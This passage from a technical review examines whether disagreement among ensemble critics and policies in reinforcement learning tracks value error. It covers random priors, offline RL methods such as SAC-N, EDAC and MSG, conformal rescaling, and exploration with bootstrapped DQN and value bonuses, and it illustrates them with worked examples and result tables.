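The cosine priors were best at detecting unfamiliar points, but the plain bootstrapped ensemble tracked error best on the eight datasets. Even its correlation with error was weak. A correlation of 0.3 means that a straight-line fit to the spread accounts for only about 9% of the variance in the errors. The ensemble's correlation also ranged from 0.005 to 0.617 across datasets.

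The experimental design may explain why the rankings differ. The methods with priors computed their spread from the inputs alone, while a separate network learned the predictions, so their spread could reflect where data were missing but not where the function was hard to learn. The bootstrapped members all fitted the actual targets, so difficult regions could make them disagree. All the correlations on the eight datasets rely on an approximate measure of error. The noise-free answers were unknown, so the team measured error against the predictions of a network trained on the full data.

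### How a random prior disturbs TD learning

With a prior, a member's Q-value is f + g, where f is the trainable network and g the fixed random function. Substituting this into the TD update shows that f learns as if the reward were

r + γg(s′, a′) − g(s, a)

If γ is 0.9 and g is 0.5 now and 2 at the next step, f receives an extra reward of 0.9 × 2 − 0.5 = 1.3 that is unrelated to the task. These extra rewards add up to −g along a route, just as the invented rewards of universal value-function uncertainties add up to g, so a network that fitted every target perfectly would still learn the right value. But real networks fit imperfectly, and their errors enter the next round of targets. Diaz-Bone and colleagues describe this as the prior leaking into the reward signal as noise.

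Their remedy splits the Q-value into four parts, Q = b + g + c + h, and trains three of them separately:

b(s, a) → r + γb(s′, a′)

c(s, a) → −g(s, a)

h(s, a) → γ(g + c + h)(s′, a′)

The base network b learns the value from rewards alone. The corrector c cancels the prior where there are data, and h carries what remains of the prior back from later states. All members share b, but each has its own g, c and h.

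Ordinary TD learning constrains only the sum of the parts. If b is 1 above its target and c is 1 below its target, the errors cancel and the loss is zero, so training corrects neither. The separated loss gives each part a penalty of 1. Diaz-Bone and colleagues show that, for networks flexible enough to fit their targets, minimising the separated loss also minimises the ordinary one.

After training, the part that differs between members equals the discounted sum of the leftovers g + c along the policy's trajectory. Uncertainty about later states therefore reaches earlier ones, as with independent targets. However, because the members share a base network, they never disagree about how to extrapolate from observed rewards, and any error in b affects them all equally.

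### Checking critics against simulated returns

Diaz-Bone and colleagues tested the separated loss on a simulated cart that has to swing a pole upright. They froze a partly trained policy and trained only its critics for two million steps. They used 120 test states, made up of 20 rotation speeds for each of six configurations, which ranged from a balanced pole to a hanging one with the cart near the end of its rail. The reference value for each state was the average return over 16 runs of up to 2,500 steps.

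They used 30,000 visited states to estimate how often the policy came near each test state. They labeled the most visited third of the test states familiar and the least visited third unfamiliar, and left the middle third out of the AUROC test. Leaving it out makes familiar and unfamiliar states easier to separate than they would be in practice.

The separated loss improved both the AUROC and the correlation with error across the length scales tested. With ordinary TD learning at ℓ = 1, the spread differed little between frequently visited and unfamiliar states. The separated loss reduced the spread in states the policy had visited and kept it high elsewhere. On a running robot with 17 state dimensions, the separated loss improved both measures only for length scales of 2.5 or more.

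Both methods still predicted values poorly in some rarely visited regions, and Diaz-Bone and colleagues warn against reading the spread as a calibrated interval. Each setting had only three runs. Both methods used cosine priors, so the experiment shows that the separated loss helps critics with such priors, but does not compare these critics with an ordinary ensemble.

### Exploration and the loss of plasticity

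The full exploration method, DEVOTE, passes back the absolute size of each leftover. Without discounting, leftovers of 1 and −1 along a route would add up to 2, whereas they would cancel in the signed version. The agent then maximises the base value plus the average of these totals across ensemble members. That average measures how much novelty the agent can reach rather than the spread of its value estimates, so DEVOTE's exploration scores are only indirect evidence about whether spread tracks error.

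As the agent explores, the corrector cancels the priors in visited states, and the remaining novelty shifts to other states. The networks that follow this novelty must keep relearning, but neural networks can gradually lose the ability to do this, a problem called loss of plasticity. In a U-shaped maze without rewards, the agent stayed in the part it already knew and did not visit the other arm. Meanwhile, a growing share of the neurons in its exploration policy became dormant, meaning that their average activity was at most 5% of their layer's average.

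Diaz-Bone and colleagues periodically mix fresh random weights into h and the exploration policy. Stronger mixing let the agent cover more of the maze. Moderate mixing nearly eliminated dormant neurons, but the agent still underexplored the maze, so dormancy does not fully explain the failure. An alarm based on h could have a similar problem, because its estimates of future uncertainty would become outdated if the network stopped learning.

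In tests without rewards, over five runs each, DEVOTE visited more states than every competitor in a spiral maze and with the running robot, and it matched the best competitor in a grid task. The competitors' results varied by task. An ensemble with ordinary network priors did well in the maze but gained little in the other two tasks. Random network distillation helped in those two but failed in the maze. DEVOTE also earned the highest returns in two tasks with rewards, where a four-legged robot had to walk around a wall and a robot arm had to move a cube.

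After a preliminary comparison, the team chose a length scale of 1 for the spiral maze and 7.5 for the running robot. A designer can tune the length scale for exploration by trying several settings, but this is harder for an alarm meant for situations that nobody has seen yet.

### Whether the members differ enough

Networks trained from different starting weights can still make similar predictions. Vieira, Ribeiro and Borovitskiy (2026) studied graph neural networks, which process linked data, such as roads or molecules, by repeatedly combining each node's information with its neighbours' (*Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?*). On classification tasks, an ensemble of five assigned less than 1% more probability to the correct answers than a single network did. On regression tasks, the gain was typically about 5%, compared with about 20% in well-known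 image benchmarks. Ensembles of ten showed the same pattern.

Most of the regression gain came from better average predictions. When Vieira and colleagues kept the ensemble's average but removed the disagreement from its stated uncertainty, they preserved nearly all of the gain on two of three tasks. Disagreement stayed low even when the test data differed from the training data and accuracy fell, so low disagreement did not mean that the networks had little left to learn. The ensemble's gain over a single network stayed below 3% in those tests.

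Averaging the ensemble members' weights into one network generally gave worse results than using a single member, which suggests that the members had found different weights for nearly the same function.

Vieira and colleagues attribute the agreement partly to smoothing. Combining information from neighbouring nodes tends to make their predictions similar, and the training labels fix the predictions at some nodes. For example, three nodes might lie in a row, with labels of 0 and 2 at the ends and a prediction of z in the middle. Their roughness, the sum of squared differences between neighbours, is then z² + (2 − z)² = 2 + 2(z − 1)². If the ensemble members fit the labels and their average roughness is at most 2.02, the variance of z across members cannot exceed 0.01. Their theorem extends this argument to whole graphs.

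The bound does not apply to ordinary critics, which have no built-in links between neighbouring states. In a demonstration with nodes along a line, members of an ordinary neural network ensemble disagreed freely between the labelled points. Critics that use a graph network, for example to control traffic, could agree too much. Members can also agree too much without a graph, as in the ordinary ensemble that became confident between clusters. Different weights are not evidence of diversity, so researchers have to compare the critics' outputs.

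*A Survey on Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes a simple method that trained each Q-function in an ensemble on a separate part of the dataset. Even so, the Q-functions differed very little, and the ensemble underestimated its uncertainty.

*Behavior-Consistent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found more encouraging evidence by comparing two critics trained in the same run with critics from ten independent runs. Across 18 control tasks, early disagreement between the paired critics accounted for 77% of the variation in how much the independent runs' values later differed. Disagreement between two critics can therefore indicate which tasks produce unstable values. However, this doesn't show that disagreement identifies the states where values are wrong, because the comparison was between tasks rather than states and the independent runs may share an error.

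### How many members a stable spread needs

The number of members affects both the average size of the spread and its precision. Suppose J critics have errors with mean zero and variance σ², and any two errors have correlation ρ. The expected squared spread is then

σ²(1 − ρ)(J − 1)/J

*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) derives the formula for groups of AI judges, but the same algebra applies to critics. With σ = 1 and ρ = 0.9, five critics have an expected squared spread of 0.08, while the expected squared error of their mean is 0.92. With 100 critics the figures are 0.099 and 0.901, so adding members barely reduces the error when their errors are this strongly correlated.

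More members make the spread less noisy. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (Tangsali, Nabian and colleagues, 2026) gives the relative standard error of the spread of S independent, normally distributed predictions as approximately 1/√(2(S − 1)). That is 35% for five members, 24% for ten and 10% for fifty. So with five critics, one state may be no more uncertain than another even if its spread is a third larger.

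Tangsali and colleagues tested how the number of dropout passes affects the spread of predictions for one simulated airflow. The spread from 5 random passes had a rank correlation of 0.86 with the spread from 40, rising to 0.94 for 10 passes and 0.98 for 20. The spread's correlation with the actual error improved less, from 0.57 with 5 passes to 0.66 with 40. Passes through one network may be less independent than separate critics, so these figures are only a rough guide for ensembles.

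Results averaged over many inputs can hide this noise. *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2022) found fairly stable uncertainty estimates with 2 to 50 members on a classification task. *Offline Policy Comparison with Confidence* (2022) compared ensembles of 10 to 100 learned models of the environment. Its main measure of how well confidence predicted errors did not differ significantly between ensemble sizes, although two other measures typically improved with larger ensembles. An alarm evaluates one state at a time, so it depends more on the precision of each spread than these averages do.

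Adding critics also makes an agent more cautious if it uses the lowest of their estimates. The lowest of two independent, normally distributed estimates is on average 0.56 standard deviations below the mean. With five such estimates the average gap is 1.16 standard deviations, and with fifty it is 2.25, even though the underlying uncertainty is the same.

### Spreads in arbitrary units

Tangsali and colleagues trained five networks to predict the pressure and friction of air on fastback cars, and tested them on two other body shapes as well as fastbacks. Within each car, the rank correlation between the spread of the networks' predictions and their error was about 0.55 for all three shapes. The raw spreads were much too small, so the team multiplied them by factors of 2.6 to 3.4, fitted on separate fastbacks.

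| Body shape | Errors within 1.96 spreads, raw | After rescaling | AUROC against fastbacks | Pressure error relative to fastbacks | Pressure spread relative to fastbacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fastback | 68% | 95% | – | 1 | 1 |
| Notchback | 66% | 95% | 0.56 | 1.04 | 1.01 |
| Estateback | 67% | 95% | 0.88 | 1.35 | 1.11 |

Rescaling worked well on average, even for the unfamiliar shapes. But the pressure error was 35% higher on estatebacks than on fastbacks, while the spread was only 11% higher. Multiplying all spreads by the same factor cannot correct this mismatch. For airfoils at angles outside the training range, the team tested two other uncertainty methods but no ensemble. After rescaling on familiar angles, typical errors at the new angles were 2.0 and 4.7 times the stated uncertainty.

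*Adaptive Ensemble Aggregation for Actor-Critics* (2025) found that disagreement among critics generally fell during training, especially relative to the growing Q-values. A threshold chosen early in training may therefore be far too high later.

### Conformal correction and its limits

Conformal prediction uses held-out errors to set a threshold with a guaranteed error rate. Suppose we have nine held-out errors and a tenth comes from the same source. If every ordering of the ten errors is equally likely, the tenth is equally likely to have any rank. The chance that it exceeds all the others is therefore at most 1 in 10, so the largest held-out error is a valid 90% threshold. This holds for any shape of error distribution.

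*UNIQ* (Upadhyay, 2026) uses held-out error to scale ensemble disagreement in offline reinforcement learning. It sets aside 20% of the dataset and computes the absolute TD error of the ensemble's mean value on each held-out transition, |r + γV(s′) − V(s)|. It then chooses a threshold q that covers 90% of these errors. A state's uncertainty is the spread of the ensemble's value estimates for that state divided by q, and UNIQ makes its value estimate more conservative where this ratio is high.

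Dividing every spread by the same q does not change which states rank as most uncertain, so Upadhyay calls the correction a global rescaling and says it gives no guarantee for individual states. The conformal guarantee covers the TD error of a new transition from the same dataset, but not the spread itself or the distance between the estimated and true values.

TD errors can differ greatly from both. In the three-state chain with independent targets, the critics' mean fits the recorded transitions exactly, so q is zero, even though the values depend on a guess about an untried action. The critics still disagree at s₁ and s₂, the two recorded states, so both exceed the threshold. Upadhyay argues that at most 10% of familiar states should exceed it, but the proof assumes that spreads and TD errors rise together. Noise can cause the opposite problem. If most held-out transitions give a reward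 of 0 or 20 with equal probability, even perfect critics have TD errors of 10, and the large q makes every spread look small.

UNIQ averaged 85.2 on nine simulated robot tasks, compared with 81.6 for the method it builds on. The contribution of the conformal correction is much less clear. On one task with mixed-quality data, a version with the correction scored 59.3 and a version without it scored 16.1, but only the second version penalized the spread. With the same penalty in both versions, the score was 13.7 with the correction and 16.1 without it. Over four tasks, a version with one ensemble member, and so no disagreement, averaged 59.1, compared with 59.4 for the full method. These comparisons used a single run each.

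The conformal guarantee also requires exchangeability, which means that reordering the held-out and new examples would not change their joint probability. *High Probability Risk Control for Online Policy Learning* (2026) describes this informally as a distribution that stays the same across environments and over time. A random split of a fixed dataset meets this condition, but a policy that acts differently after training will visit different states. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (2025) notes that every policy update violates exchangeability. Its method enlarges the threshold after each update, which requires a bound on how much a change in the policy can increase the error.

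Another option is to reweight the held-out errors. If a kind of state makes up 10% of the held-out data but 50% of what the new policy will encounter, its errors receive five times their usual weight. This can correct for covariate shift, a change in which inputs occur. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) reports that practical use has been held back because such weights are hard to compute, particularly when inputs have many dimensions. Reweighting cannot help with states that never occur in the held-out data, or when the same action in the same state starts to have different consequences. Other methods adjust the threshold as new errors arrive, but the agent has to make some mistakes before the threshold can reflect them.

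## What exploration and offline learning results show

Few experiments compare disagreement with known error, but many researchers have trained agents to act on disagreement and measured their returns. If acting on disagreement raises returns, it probably carries some information about error. This evidence is indirect, because an ensemble can also affect returns in ways unrelated to uncertainty, such as lowering inflated value estimates, averaging out noise and adding capacity. Average returns are also a poor measure of the risk of rare disasters.

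### Why offline training favours overestimated actions

An offline agent trains its policy to choose the actions its critic rates most highly. Suppose a state has ten actions that never occur in the data. Each has a true value of 10, and the critic's errors on them are independent, with a standard deviation of 3. The largest of the ten errors is on average 1.54 standard deviations above zero, so the policy chooses an action that the critic rates at about 14.6. This happens even if the critic is unbiased on each action, because picking the highest estimate favours positive errors. TD learning then passes the extra 4.6, discounted, back to earlier states, where the policy again picks the most overrated action.

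An offline agent cannot correct an overestimated action value by trying the action, so the error stays and may grow with each update. In *Uncertainty-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Diversified Q-Ensemble*, An, Moon and colleagues (2021) measured the effect on performance by testing soft actor-critic (SAC) on 18 datasets from three simulated robots. SAC is a standard algorithm that already limits overestimation by taking the lower of two critics' values. It averaged 16.2, compared with 49.9 for a policy that copied the recorded actions, on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and an expert trained online scores 100.

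### The lowest of N critics

An and colleagues' first remedy, SAC-N, raises the number of critics from two to N. All the critics train on the same target, which uses their lowest estimate for the next state. The policy also maximises the lowest estimate, so an action scores well only if every critic's estimate for it is high. When the choice is between separate actions, this amounts to using the box-shaped set of plausible values described earlier.

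If the estimates are N independent draws from a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation σ, the lowest is on average approximately

m − Φ⁻¹((N − π/8)/(N − π/4 + 1)) σ

Here Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. Taking the minimum therefore resembles subtracting a multiple of the spread, and N determines the multiple. It is 0.60 for two critics (the exact figure is 0.56), 1.56 for ten and 3.03 for 500, so going from ten critics to 500 only about doubles the penalty. If the approximation captured everything that matters, ten critics with an explicit penalty of three times the spread would do as well as 500 critics.

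An and colleagues used data from a two-legged running robot to compare ten critics' values for actions from the policy that collected the data and for random actions. The values were more spread out for the random actions throughout training. The gap between their mean and minimum closely followed this spread, and adding critics penalised random actions even more heavily relative to recorded ones.

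This pattern must hold if ensemble disagreement measures epistemic uncertainty, but random actions are an easy test. A trained policy picks actions because the critics assign them high values, and the critics' estimates may differ less for those actions than for random ones.

| Method | Average, 18 datasets | Hopping robot, mediocre data |
|---|---|---|
| Copying the recorded actions | 49.9 | 54.1 |
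| SAC, 2 critics | 16.2 | 0.8 |
| CQL | 73.7 | 61.9 |
| SAC-N, 10 to 500 critics | 84.5 | 100.3 |
| EDAC, 10 to 50 critics | 85.2 | 101.6 |

Conservative Q-learning (CQL) lowers the values of actions outside the data whether or not critics agree about them. Its scores here come from An and colleagues' runs, and the original CQL paper reported 86.6 for the hopping robot. "Mediocre" data come from a policy about a third as good as the expert. SAC-N reached expert level on these data but needed 500 critics.

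### When critics agree about the slope

An and colleagues traced the need for so many critics to the critics' gradients, which describe how each critic's estimate changes with the action. For the hopping robot, returns were much lower when these gradients pointed in similar directions.

In a hypothetical example, two critics assign the same value to a recorded action with two components. Their gradients with respect to the action have length 1 and point about 6 degrees from the first component's axis, one on each side. Moving the action one unit along that axis raises both estimates by 0.995, so the critics still agree and the minimum rises by the same amount. Moving it one unit along the other axis raises one estimate by 0.1 and lowers the other by 0.1. Policy training follows the average gradient, which points along the first axis, where taking the minimum imposes no penalty.

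Their proof covers any number of critics that agree at a recorded action and are linear around it, with gradients of length 1. Suppose that the cosine similarity between any two gradients is at least 1 − ε, where 1 means parallel and −1 means opposite. Then there is at least one direction in which the variance across critics, at a distance k from the recorded action, is no more than

k²ε(N − 1)/(Nd)

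Here d is the number of components in an action. With ten critics, three components and ε = 0.01, the spread at a distance of 1 in that direction is at most 0.055, while a single estimate can change by as much as 1 over the same distance. The theorem guarantees that such a direction exists, but not that the policy will move in it.

Their second method, the ensemble-diversified actor-critic (EDAC), adds a term to the critics' loss that penalises similar gradients at recorded actions. When the gradients point in many directions, a step away from a recorded action lowers some estimates relative to the others, and the minimum falls below the mean. For the hopping robot on mediocre data, EDAC needed 50 critics instead of 500, which reduced memory from 5.1 to 1.8 gigabytes and time per 1,000 training steps from 44 to 31 seconds.

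The diversity term also makes disagreement near recorded actions depend partly on a weight the designer chooses, rather than only on the data, much as disagreement depends on the scale of a prior function. Since this disagreement grows with distance from the recorded action in most directions, it partly measures distance from the data. The penalty was still selective, because the policies from SAC-N and EDAC chose actions over a wider range of distances from the recorded ones than CQL's policies did, and achieved higher returns.

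Yu, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Diverse Randomized Value Functions*, warn that a large ensemble can collapse into a few groups of critics with similar predictions. Their method makes the critics' predictions differ more for the unfamiliar actions that the learned policy would choose, where overestimates do the most harm.

### Mazes and independent targets

Ghasemipour and colleagues' method, MSG (model standard-deviation gradients), gives each critic its own target and trains the policy to maximise the mean of the critics' values minus a multiple of their spread. It succeeded most clearly in mazes where a simulated four-legged robot must walk from one corner to the opposite one. The data contain walks along arbitrary paths, and the only reward is 1 for reaching the goal. The agent has to join pieces of different walks, so errors about later states matter over long routes.

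| Maze and data | IQL | MSG, 4 critics | MSG, 64 critics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium, "play" | 71.2 | 83.0 | 89.6 |
| Medium, "diverse" | 70.0 | 83.0 | 88.6 |
| Large, "play" | 39.6 | 46.8 | 72.6 |
| Large, "diverse" | 47.5 | 58.2 | 71.4 |

The scores are percentages of successful episodes. Implicit Q-learning (IQL), which never evaluates actions outside the data, was the best earlier method. Conservative Q-learning (CQL) scored only about 15 in the large mazes.

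Ghasemipour and colleagues tuned the penalty for each maze, and the best setting was four or eight times the ensemble's spread. If the spread were the standard deviation of a normally distributed belief, the true value would fall more than four spreads below the mean only about three times in 100,000. Because such a large penalty worked best, the spread was probably far smaller than the errors at the actions the policy tended to choose. The results therefore support using a tuned multiple of the spread as a penalty, but they do not support treating the spread itself as an estimate of the size of the error.

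A comparison of targets narrows down the possible reasons MSG beat IQL. Ghasemipour and colleagues changed two lines of code so that the critics shared a cautious target. The shared-target versions failed completely in the medium and large mazes with both 4 and 64 critics, whether the target used the lowest estimate or the mean minus the spread. The number and size of the networks stayed the same, so extra capacity cannot explain MSG's advantage over these versions. The result fits the theorem that shared targets mishandle uncertainty about later states. It doesn't establish that the spreads from independent targets matched the true errors, because penalties that accumulate over a long route could also have made the shared-target versions too pessimistic to learn anything.

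The choice between shared and independent estimates mattered less on walking, running and hopping tasks. Four critics that shared the lowest estimate did as well as four independent ones, but with 64 critics the shared version did significantly worse on 7 of 12 datasets. SAC-N also shares the lowest estimate, yet it succeeded on such tasks with up to 500 critics, probably because An and colleagues tuned the number of critics for each robot. A fixed 64 may be much too cautious for some robots.

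On these tasks, raising the number of independent critics from 4 to 64 made no noticeable difference either. Ghasemipour and colleagues attribute this to narrow datasets that resemble demonstrations. If a policy can do well by staying near the recorded actions, its score is weak evidence of how good the spread is elsewhere. When the data came only from experts, MSG needed a CQL-style penalty on unrecorded actions in addition to disagreement. Ghasemipour and colleagues suggest that critics cannot predict the value of poor actions if the data contain none.

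### Cheaper ensembles

Separate networks take a lot of compute, so Ghasemipour and colleagues also tried three designs that share most of their weights. The first used separate output heads on a common network. The second, MIMO (multi-input multi-output), used a single network to handle several inputs and outputs at once. The third was the batch ensemble, whose members share each weight matrix and differ only by a few multipliers. Batch ensembles did best of the three on the walking, running and hopping tasks. In the mazes, all three designs failed for most settings of the penalty, including settings where separate networks worked.

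Nguyen, Luu and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-Aware Rank-One MIMO Q Network Framework for Accelerated Offline Reinforcement Learning*, had more success with a close relative of the batch ensemble. In each layer, member k uses the weights

Wₖ = W ∘ (vₖsₖᵀ)

All members share the matrix W. Each member also has its own vectors vₖ and sₖ, whose outer product is a matrix the same size as W, and ∘ denotes multiplying the two matrices entry by entry. For a layer with 256 inputs and 256 outputs, ten separate members need 655,360 weights in total, while ten rank-one members need 70,656.

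Over 15 datasets from the same three robots, the rank-one ensemble averaged 83.6, and EDAC with ten critics averaged 71.2. This comparison favors the rank-one ensemble because EDAC needs more critics for the hopping robot. An and colleagues used 50 there, and their published scores on the same 15 datasets average 82.9, so the rank-one ensemble roughly matched the full EDAC. It took 18 seconds to run 1,000 training steps, while PBRL, another ensemble method, took 103. Nguyen and colleagues did not test the rank-one ensemble in the mazes where batch ensembles had failed.

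They also varied the number of members on one dataset from a walking robot:

| Members | Score | Average value estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.19 | 3 × 10¹¹ |
| 5 | 92.9 | 410 |
| 10 | 112.8 | 373 |
| 15 | 23 | −5 × 10⁶ |
| 20 | 0.4 | −2 × 10¹² |

With two members, overestimates compounded until the values exploded, while with 15 or 20 the values fell far too low. Adding members made the estimates more pessimistic, and only an intermediate number worked. On the same dataset, An and colleagues' 20 separate critics scored 116.7. The two methods differ in other respects, but the contrast suggests that 20 rank-one members cannot simply replace 20 separate networks.

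### Exploring with one member at a time

An exploring agent treats disagreement as a reason to try an action. Bootstrapped DQN does this without calculating the spread of its ensemble's estimates. It picks one of its heads at random at the start of each episode and uses that head's value estimates to choose actions until the episode ends. If the head overestimates the value of an unexplored route, the agent follows the whole route, and what it finds there corrects the estimate.

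The standard test for this behaviour is a grid called Deep Sea. The agent receives a large reward only if it moves right at every step, and each move right carries a small penalty. On a grid with 20 rows, an agent that moves at random succeeds about once in a million episodes. *Behaviour Suite for Reinforcement Learning* (2019) compared bootstrapped DQN with ordinary DQN and a common actor-critic method, and only bootstrapped DQN continued to learn well as the grid grew.

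The Atari results were more mixed. Osband and colleagues found that bootstrapped DQN typically reached human-level scores with less experience than DQN, but on most games where DQN never reached those scores, bootstrapped DQN didn't either. In *Frostbite*, it reached the game's second level much sooner than DQN, but then its performance crashed because the network became unstable.

A later experiment casts doubt on how much of the Atari gain came from exploration. In *The Curse of Diversity in Ensemble-Based Exploration*, Lin, D'Oro and colleagues (2024) trained bootstrapped DQN with ten separate networks on 55 Atari games. They then tested it both with one randomly chosen member playing each episode and with all ten members voting on every action. In most games, the individual members did worse than an ordinary single agent trained on the same amount of data. Voting often made up the loss.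 In most of the games where the voting ensemble beat the single agent, its individual members did significantly worse than that agent, so most of the ensemble's advantage came from the vote.

One rival explanation for an ensemble's success is smoothing, in which voting can improve the choice of action without any measure of uncertainty. If three members each choose the right action 70% of the time and their mistakes are independent, the majority is right 78% of the time.

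The members learned poorly because each had collected only a tenth of the data it trained on. Lin and colleagues tested this explanation with pairs of agents that trained on the same batches, with one agent acting in 90% of the episodes and the other in 10%. The agent that acted less often did much worse, and the gap was about as large as the one between ensemble members and a single agent. The two gaps also tended to be large in the same games. Outside Atari, ensemble members did worse than a single agent in three of four robot-control tasks.

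Diverse exploration may still be useful despite these results. Ensemble members outperformed the less active agent of the pair, even though their data came from many more policies that differed from their own. Lin and colleagues infer that the wider range of experience was probably very valuable, but that the difficulty of learning from it hid the benefit.

The experiments revealed no easy remedy. Storing more past experience helped in some robot tasks but not consistently in Atari. Using fewer ensemble members, or having them share more layers, improved each member but made the members more alike, so voting helped less. Training each member to predict the others' values as well as its own reduced the problem.

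The finding complicates using the members' disagreement to measure ignorance. Even in states the ensemble has visited often, a member may estimate a value badly because it learns inefficiently from the other members' experience. Part of the disagreement may therefore come from the training method rather than a lack of data.

### Bonuses for actions never tried

Another common way to explore is to add a bonus to the reward when a transition is unfamiliar. The agent can learn about this bonus only after it has made the transition, so the bonus encourages it to return to places it has found but not to visit new ones. For example, an agent that has never turned left at a junction has never received a bonus for doing so and may have no reason to try.

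Wahab, Kumaraswamy and White (2026), in *Value Bonuses using Ensemble Errors for Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, attach the bonus to the value of an action instead. Each ensemble member pairs a fixed random function fᵢ with a network f̂ᵢ that learns to match it by TD learning. The reward for this learning is the same invented one that universal value-function uncertainties use. The agent then takes the action with the highest

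Q(s, a) + c · maxᵢ |f̂ᵢ(s, a) − fᵢ(s, a)|

The constant c sets the strength of the bonus. For an untried action, fᵢ and f̂ᵢ are still unrelated random functions, so their difference is usually large, and it shrinks towards zero with experience. The method trains one member per step, so it makes roughly twice as many updates as ordinary Q-learning.

Wahab and colleagues compared exploration methods in Deep Sea grids without rewards. Their method visited every state at every grid size, including all 1,275 states on a grid of size 50. Bootstrapped DQN did so at sizes 30 and 35 but not on larger grids. Two methods based on reward bonuses, one of them random network distillation, stopped finding new states much earlier.

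A version that trained f̂ᵢ with supervised learning instead of TD learning did better than the reward bonuses but worse than the full method. It shared the full method's advantage on first visits, so the remaining gap suggests that passing uncertainty about later states back to earlier ones helps.

The full method also covered the whole grid with a single random function, so exploration in this task did not require multiple ensemble members. It depended on a fixed random function and a learner whose error shrank with experience. As in DEVOTE, the bonus depends on what the agent has yet to learn about a random function, not on errors in estimating the value of real rewards. The method learned fastest on four small tasks with rewards. A single network with a random prior did about as well as bootstrapped DQN on three of them and failed only on Deep Sea.

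In River Swim, one of those tasks, the agent must swim against the current to reach a large reward. Wahab and colleagues noticed that the usual network initialisation often gives higher values to larger inputs, which correspond to the correct direction in the standard version. This made algorithms such as bootstrapped DQN look better than they were, so they reversed the inputs.

On six Atari games, with three runs each, the new method consistently outperformed bootstrapped DQN, but its advantage over the reward bonuses largely disappeared. Random network distillation performed similarly on three of the games and slightly better on a fourth, and no method did well in *Private Eye*.

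### Overestimation, smoothing or extra capacity

Any rule that lowers value targets can correct overestimation, regardless of what the ensemble's spread measures. If the spread measures epistemic uncertainty, the penalty must also be larger for actions whose value estimates are wrong.

Soffair and Katz (2026), in *Reducing Overestimation by Measuring Critic Disagreement in Multi-Critics Architectures*, report a gain that fits both explanations. Their method subtracts α times the spread from the lowest estimate. With two critics, the lowest estimate is already the mean minus one spread, so the method only enlarges an existing penalty. For example, if the critics estimate 8 and 12, the mean is 10 and the spread is 2. With α = 0.5, the target uses 7 instead of 8, which is the mean minus 1.5 spreads.

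At the best setting of α, average returns across six online tasks rose by 18.5% for TD3 and 18.8% for a second algorithm. Much of TD3's gain came from two tasks where the original version's results varied enormously between runs. The reported scores are averages of the best performance in each run, so they may overstate an agent's performance at the end of training.

Soffair and Katz compared their method with the unmodified algorithms but not with one that subtracted a constant of the same average size, so their results can't separate the effect of penalizing the right places from the effect of more pessimism everywhere. In their offline tests, the extra penalty also reduced the critics' disagreement, which they describe as mitigating uncertainty. But the dataset was fixed, so the agent had gained no information. Disagreement may have fallen because the policy moved towards better-known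 actions, or just because training made the critics' estimates more alike.

The ablations of UNIQ are inconclusive for another reason: each setting was run only once. A single critic did about as well as the full method. Upadhyay found that three critics without a penalty averaged 56.1 over the same four tasks, about three points less than either, but with one run per setting, a difference of this size could be chance.

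An and colleagues' ablations separate the explanations better. They kept 50 critics and the same minimum, and changed only the weight of the diversity term. The scores are for the hopping robot:

| Training data | No diversity term | Weight 1 | Weight 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random policy | 25.3 | 6.7 | 1.9 |
| Mediocre policy | 7.3 | 101.6 | 75.5 |
| Expert policy | 2.3 | 110.1 | 109.9 |
| Whole training history of a mediocre policy | 100.9 | 101.0 | 20.6 |

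Extra networks cannot explain the jumps from 7.3 to 101.6 and from 2.3 to 110.1, because every version had the same number of networks. At weight 1, the diversity term made a large difference when the data came from a single competent policy and almost none when they covered a policy's whole training history. At weight 5, the score on the whole training history collapsed. On data from a random policy, the term lowered the score at both weights. The gains on data from a single competent policy would be expected if such narrow data leave the critics too similar around the recorded actions. They could also mean that the version without the term was not pessimistic enough, since making the critics more varied lowers their minimum.

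A second comparison addresses that possibility. On expert data from a walking robot, An and colleagues rewarded the critics directly for disagreeing about recorded actions. At the strongest setting, the spread was 10.6 for recorded actions and 15.1 for random ones, and the policy's return was 368. EDAC's spreads were 1.2 and 10.5, and its return was 5,236. The policy therefore did better when the spread separated unfamiliar actions from recorded ones more sharply, even though the spread was smaller overall. The comparison is imperfect because rewarding disagreement directly also distorted the value estimates, which were far too low at the two stronger settings and exploded at the weakest.

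An and colleagues also added critics to CQL. Its score on the hopping robot's mediocre data fell from 61.9 with two critics to 43.7 with 100, so adding critics doesn't improve every algorithm. CQL already penalises unfamiliar actions and could have become too pessimistic, which weakens this result as evidence against the capacity explanation.

*Bayesian transfer for offline Q-learning with multi-task Gaussian processes* (2026) isolates the effect of uncertainty on the final decision. Its model is a Gaussian process, which provides a mean and a standard deviation for each value without an ensemble. The experiment derived two policies from the same fitted model. One maximised the mean, and the other, more cautious policy maximised the mean minus 0.75 standard deviations. With the smallest dataset, the mean-maximising policy chose a poorly covered action in 49% of test states and the cautious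 policy did so in 23%. With the largest dataset, these rates fell to 2.0% and 0.1%. The cautious policy's advantage in estimated value shrank accordingly, from 0.053 to 0.004.

Both policies used the same value estimates, so the difference can't come from extra capacity or better averaging. Subtracting the uncertainty helped most when the policy that didn't subtract it often chose the poorly covered action. A fixed penalty on that action would also have made the policy choose it less often. The uncertainty estimate identified the action without such a rule, but the experiment doesn't test whether the estimate was the right size.

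## Disagreement among policy networks

Many robots learn a policy by copying demonstrations, without training a critic. An ensemble of such policies can disagree only about what to do. The disagreement is in units of action, such as degrees of steering, so a designer needs some other way to connect it to good or bad outcomes.

### Measuring disagreement over actions

For continuous actions, the usual measure is the variance across ensemble members. If an action has several components, such as steering and speed, the measure is the average of their variances. This average depends on the components' units. Recording steering in radians instead of degrees divides its variance by about 3,300, which can make disagreement over steering negligible compared with disagreement over speed.

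For discrete actions, such as moves in a game, the simplest measure is the share of members that vote for the most popular action. This share doesn't reflect how strongly each member prefers its choice. Two members that give "left" probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49 vote for different actions although their policies are nearly identical, while two that give it probabilities of 0.51 and 0.99 both vote for "left". Mutual information accounts for the strength of these preferences by subtracting the average of the members' entropies from the entropy of their average prediction. It is about 0.0003 bits for the first pair and 0.27 bits for the second.

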